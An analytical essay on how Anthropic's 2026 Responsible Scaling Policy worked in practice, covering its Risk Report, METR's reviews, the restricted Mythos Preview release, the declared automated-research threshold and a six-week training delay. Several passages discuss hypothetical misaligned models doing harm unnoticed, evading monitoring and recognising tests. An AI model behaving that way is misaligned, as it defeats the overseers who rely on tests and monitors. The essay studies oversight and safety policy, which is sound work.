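The part on misaligned AI in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight main claims. Anthropic first argues that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning that they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. It also argues that the misbehaviour it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that any severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour broadly. Other claims concern how well its monitoring and security would limit any harm. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising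 tests more often than Anthropic believes.

This format lets outsiders challenge a particular step, which they couldn't do with a bare statement that a model is safe. METR has done so for both of the reports Anthropic published in 2026. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. This finding did not show that the model was dangerous, since a poorly supported claim can still be true.

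In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but it based that view mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

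METR's reason for agreeing is worrying, because a safety argument that relies on a model not being good enough at doing harm unnoticed gets weaker each time Anthropic trains a better model. Anthropic accepts in its policy that an early case for safety may rely heavily on limits in a model's abilities, and expects to need other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. METR's review suggests that this other evidence was not yet strong.

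The reviews also come too late to affect whether Anthropic releases a model. METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research on 5 November, almost four months after the July date on which the models were assessed. Anthropic's system card for a newer model is dated four days after that review. Reviewers can publish criticism but can't block a release. Anthropic may also remove non-public information from their reviews, although METR kept the right to disclose when this happened and whether its findings depended on what was removed.

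Reports and reviews could still influence later releases by embarrassing the company, leading employees to press for changes or prompting new laws. These effects are slower and less certain than a rule against release, but they don't require the company to set the right limit in advance.

### Spring 2026: the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a limited group of organisations for defensive security work instead of releasing it to the public. The company's main concern was that the model was very good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks.

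No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy required this restriction. Version 3.1, then in force, had no threshold for cyberattacks. For the dangers that version did cover, Anthropic's plans did not include withholding a model from the public. The company promised to delay a model only if it had crossed the threshold for automated research, and then only in certain situations. Until November, Anthropic's investor filings stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold.

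Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from the policy in February without explaining why. Williams and Freund guessed that the company no longer thought such operations were likely to cause a catastrophe. About six weeks after the removal, Anthropic withheld a model from the public because of its hacking skills. But the removal probably made no difference to that decision, because the older policy had no cyber threshold either. It only listed cyber operations as an ability Anthropic was assessing, and did not specify what safeguards they would require.

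California's SB 53 covers some cyberattacks but doesn't specify when a company must withhold a model. The law could have required the restriction only if Anthropic had written such a limit into its separate framework for complying with SB 53.

Anthropic would therefore almost certainly have restricted Mythos Preview without the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had good reasons to, since restricting the model gave defenders a chance to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool, and a major attack using the model would have damaged the company as well as the victims. Anthropic's years of testing for other dangers may have made staff quicker to notice the problem, but that is hard to show.

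OpenAI had a written cyber threshold when it released Astra to customers later that year, with the model's strongest hacking functions restricted. Anthropic had no such threshold, yet it kept all of Mythos Preview from the public. This shows that a company can make a strict decision without a threshold, but not which company was more careful, because the models differed and appeared in different months. Without a threshold, though, outsiders had no written standard for judging when Anthropic could safely sell everyone a model with the same skills as Mythos Preview.

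### November 2026: Anthropic says it has met its research threshold

Anthropic announced in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph.

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards |
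| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress |

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, seems to contradict the last filing. In the card, Anthropic judged that the model, its newest, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers.

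Both statements can be true, because Anthropic can declare the threshold met before the pace of progress doubles, as long as it expects the doubling. The system card assessed a single model, while the filing was partly a forecast. Using forecasts makes sense for this danger, because by the time test results show faster progress, the research that caused it has already been done.

The evidence had been close to the threshold since August, when Anthropic reported that early indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the unredacted report that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. No one can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so deciding whether the models had crossed it required judgement.

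Outsiders have even less evidence for the November decision. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also prevented METR from publishing its forecasts for future models, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors.

Writing two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company selling shares must disclose important risks to investors, so securities law may have done as much as the safety policy to make the decision public.

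### What meeting the threshold required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or selling models. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic planned to:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security;
- keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats;
- systematically test how Claude tends to behave;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
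- publish risk reports on this work, with at least one outside reviewer.

Anthropic had already begun some of this work, launching the security projects by April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on jailbreaks on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to attack its own filters against biological weapons and compared the results with those of its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. The threshold may have encouraged Anthropic to prepare, but it's hard to identify anything the company had to start doing on 10 November.

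Anthropic's two promises to delay a model depend on its competitors, and they probably didn't apply either. One requires clear evidence that Anthropic is well ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes such evidence unlikely. The other applies only if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and Anthropic has not announced that they do.

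Anthropic based its decision on future models, which also left unclear whether the rule on outside review applied. That rule depends on a model having crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had not named a model that had. One could read the policy as requiring a review only once such a model exists, which would defeat much of the purpose of declaring the threshold early.

### The training delay and the pause in releases

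On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model files and the alignment of its next model. The delay was caused by a decision to hold the next generation of models to a higher standard, not by an incident.

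Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause will last until the company has improved its filters against misuse, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

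The policy required neither the training delay nor the release pause. Its closest provision is a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even when none of its promises applied. Anthropic also promised to keep its filters at least as strong as before, but that did not require it to stop releasing models until the filters improved.

After Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, the page still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as the current policy. The delay, the release pause and the waiting period had therefore not become policy rules. Amodei hopes to formalise them over time. Until then, Anthropic can end them without changing the policy, and the policy does not require it to explain why.

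The threshold may still have influenced the training delay. The announcement came 20 days after the filing, and the policy also emphasises security and alignment for models that automate research. But two months before the filing, Amodei had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer, and that Anthropic needed to slow down so that its work on reducing risks could keep up. Anthropic was also under public pressure. The day before it sold its shares, critics published a statement about the risks it was taking, and the statement has more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Their employer, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement.

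Anthropic would probably have slowed down in some way even without the threshold, because its chief executive had already decided that it should. The threshold more likely affected when the company slowed down, or how staff argued for the delay internally.

### How much time did the delay gain?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that those six weeks will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay.

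The two assessments measure different things. The six-week figure is the delay to one training run, which could make Anthropic lose customers and fall behind competitors. Lifland estimates when dangerous AI will arrive. The delay has little effect on that date because Anthropic's staff can continue their research and use improved methods when the run begins.

The 14-day waiting period might gain more time, because it would apply to every new frontier model. The AI Futures Project estimates its effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapidly accelerating progress:

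| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period, which Amodei proposes as a law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with a lot of uncertainty around them. The estimate for the longer period also generously assumes that the period would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

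Lifland's group brings its own policy views to the question of whether the delay is enough. It wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei, by contrast, considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland also doubts that blocking models at capability thresholds until safety improves is the best way to slow progress. His group would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research.

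A delay can also be useful without postponing dangerous AI by much. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the world is safer even if the model is just as capable. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety. The figure of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure either benefit. But to show that the time was well spent, Anthropic would have to publish what its higher standard requires and whether it met that standard before training began.

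Under the policy that Anthropic replaced in February, the first model to cross the threshold might have had to wait much longer than six weeks. That policy seemed to require security against state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky thought could take a pause of years to achieve. Anthropic might have avoided the wait by using the policy's exception for when competitors were careless, or by revising the policy.
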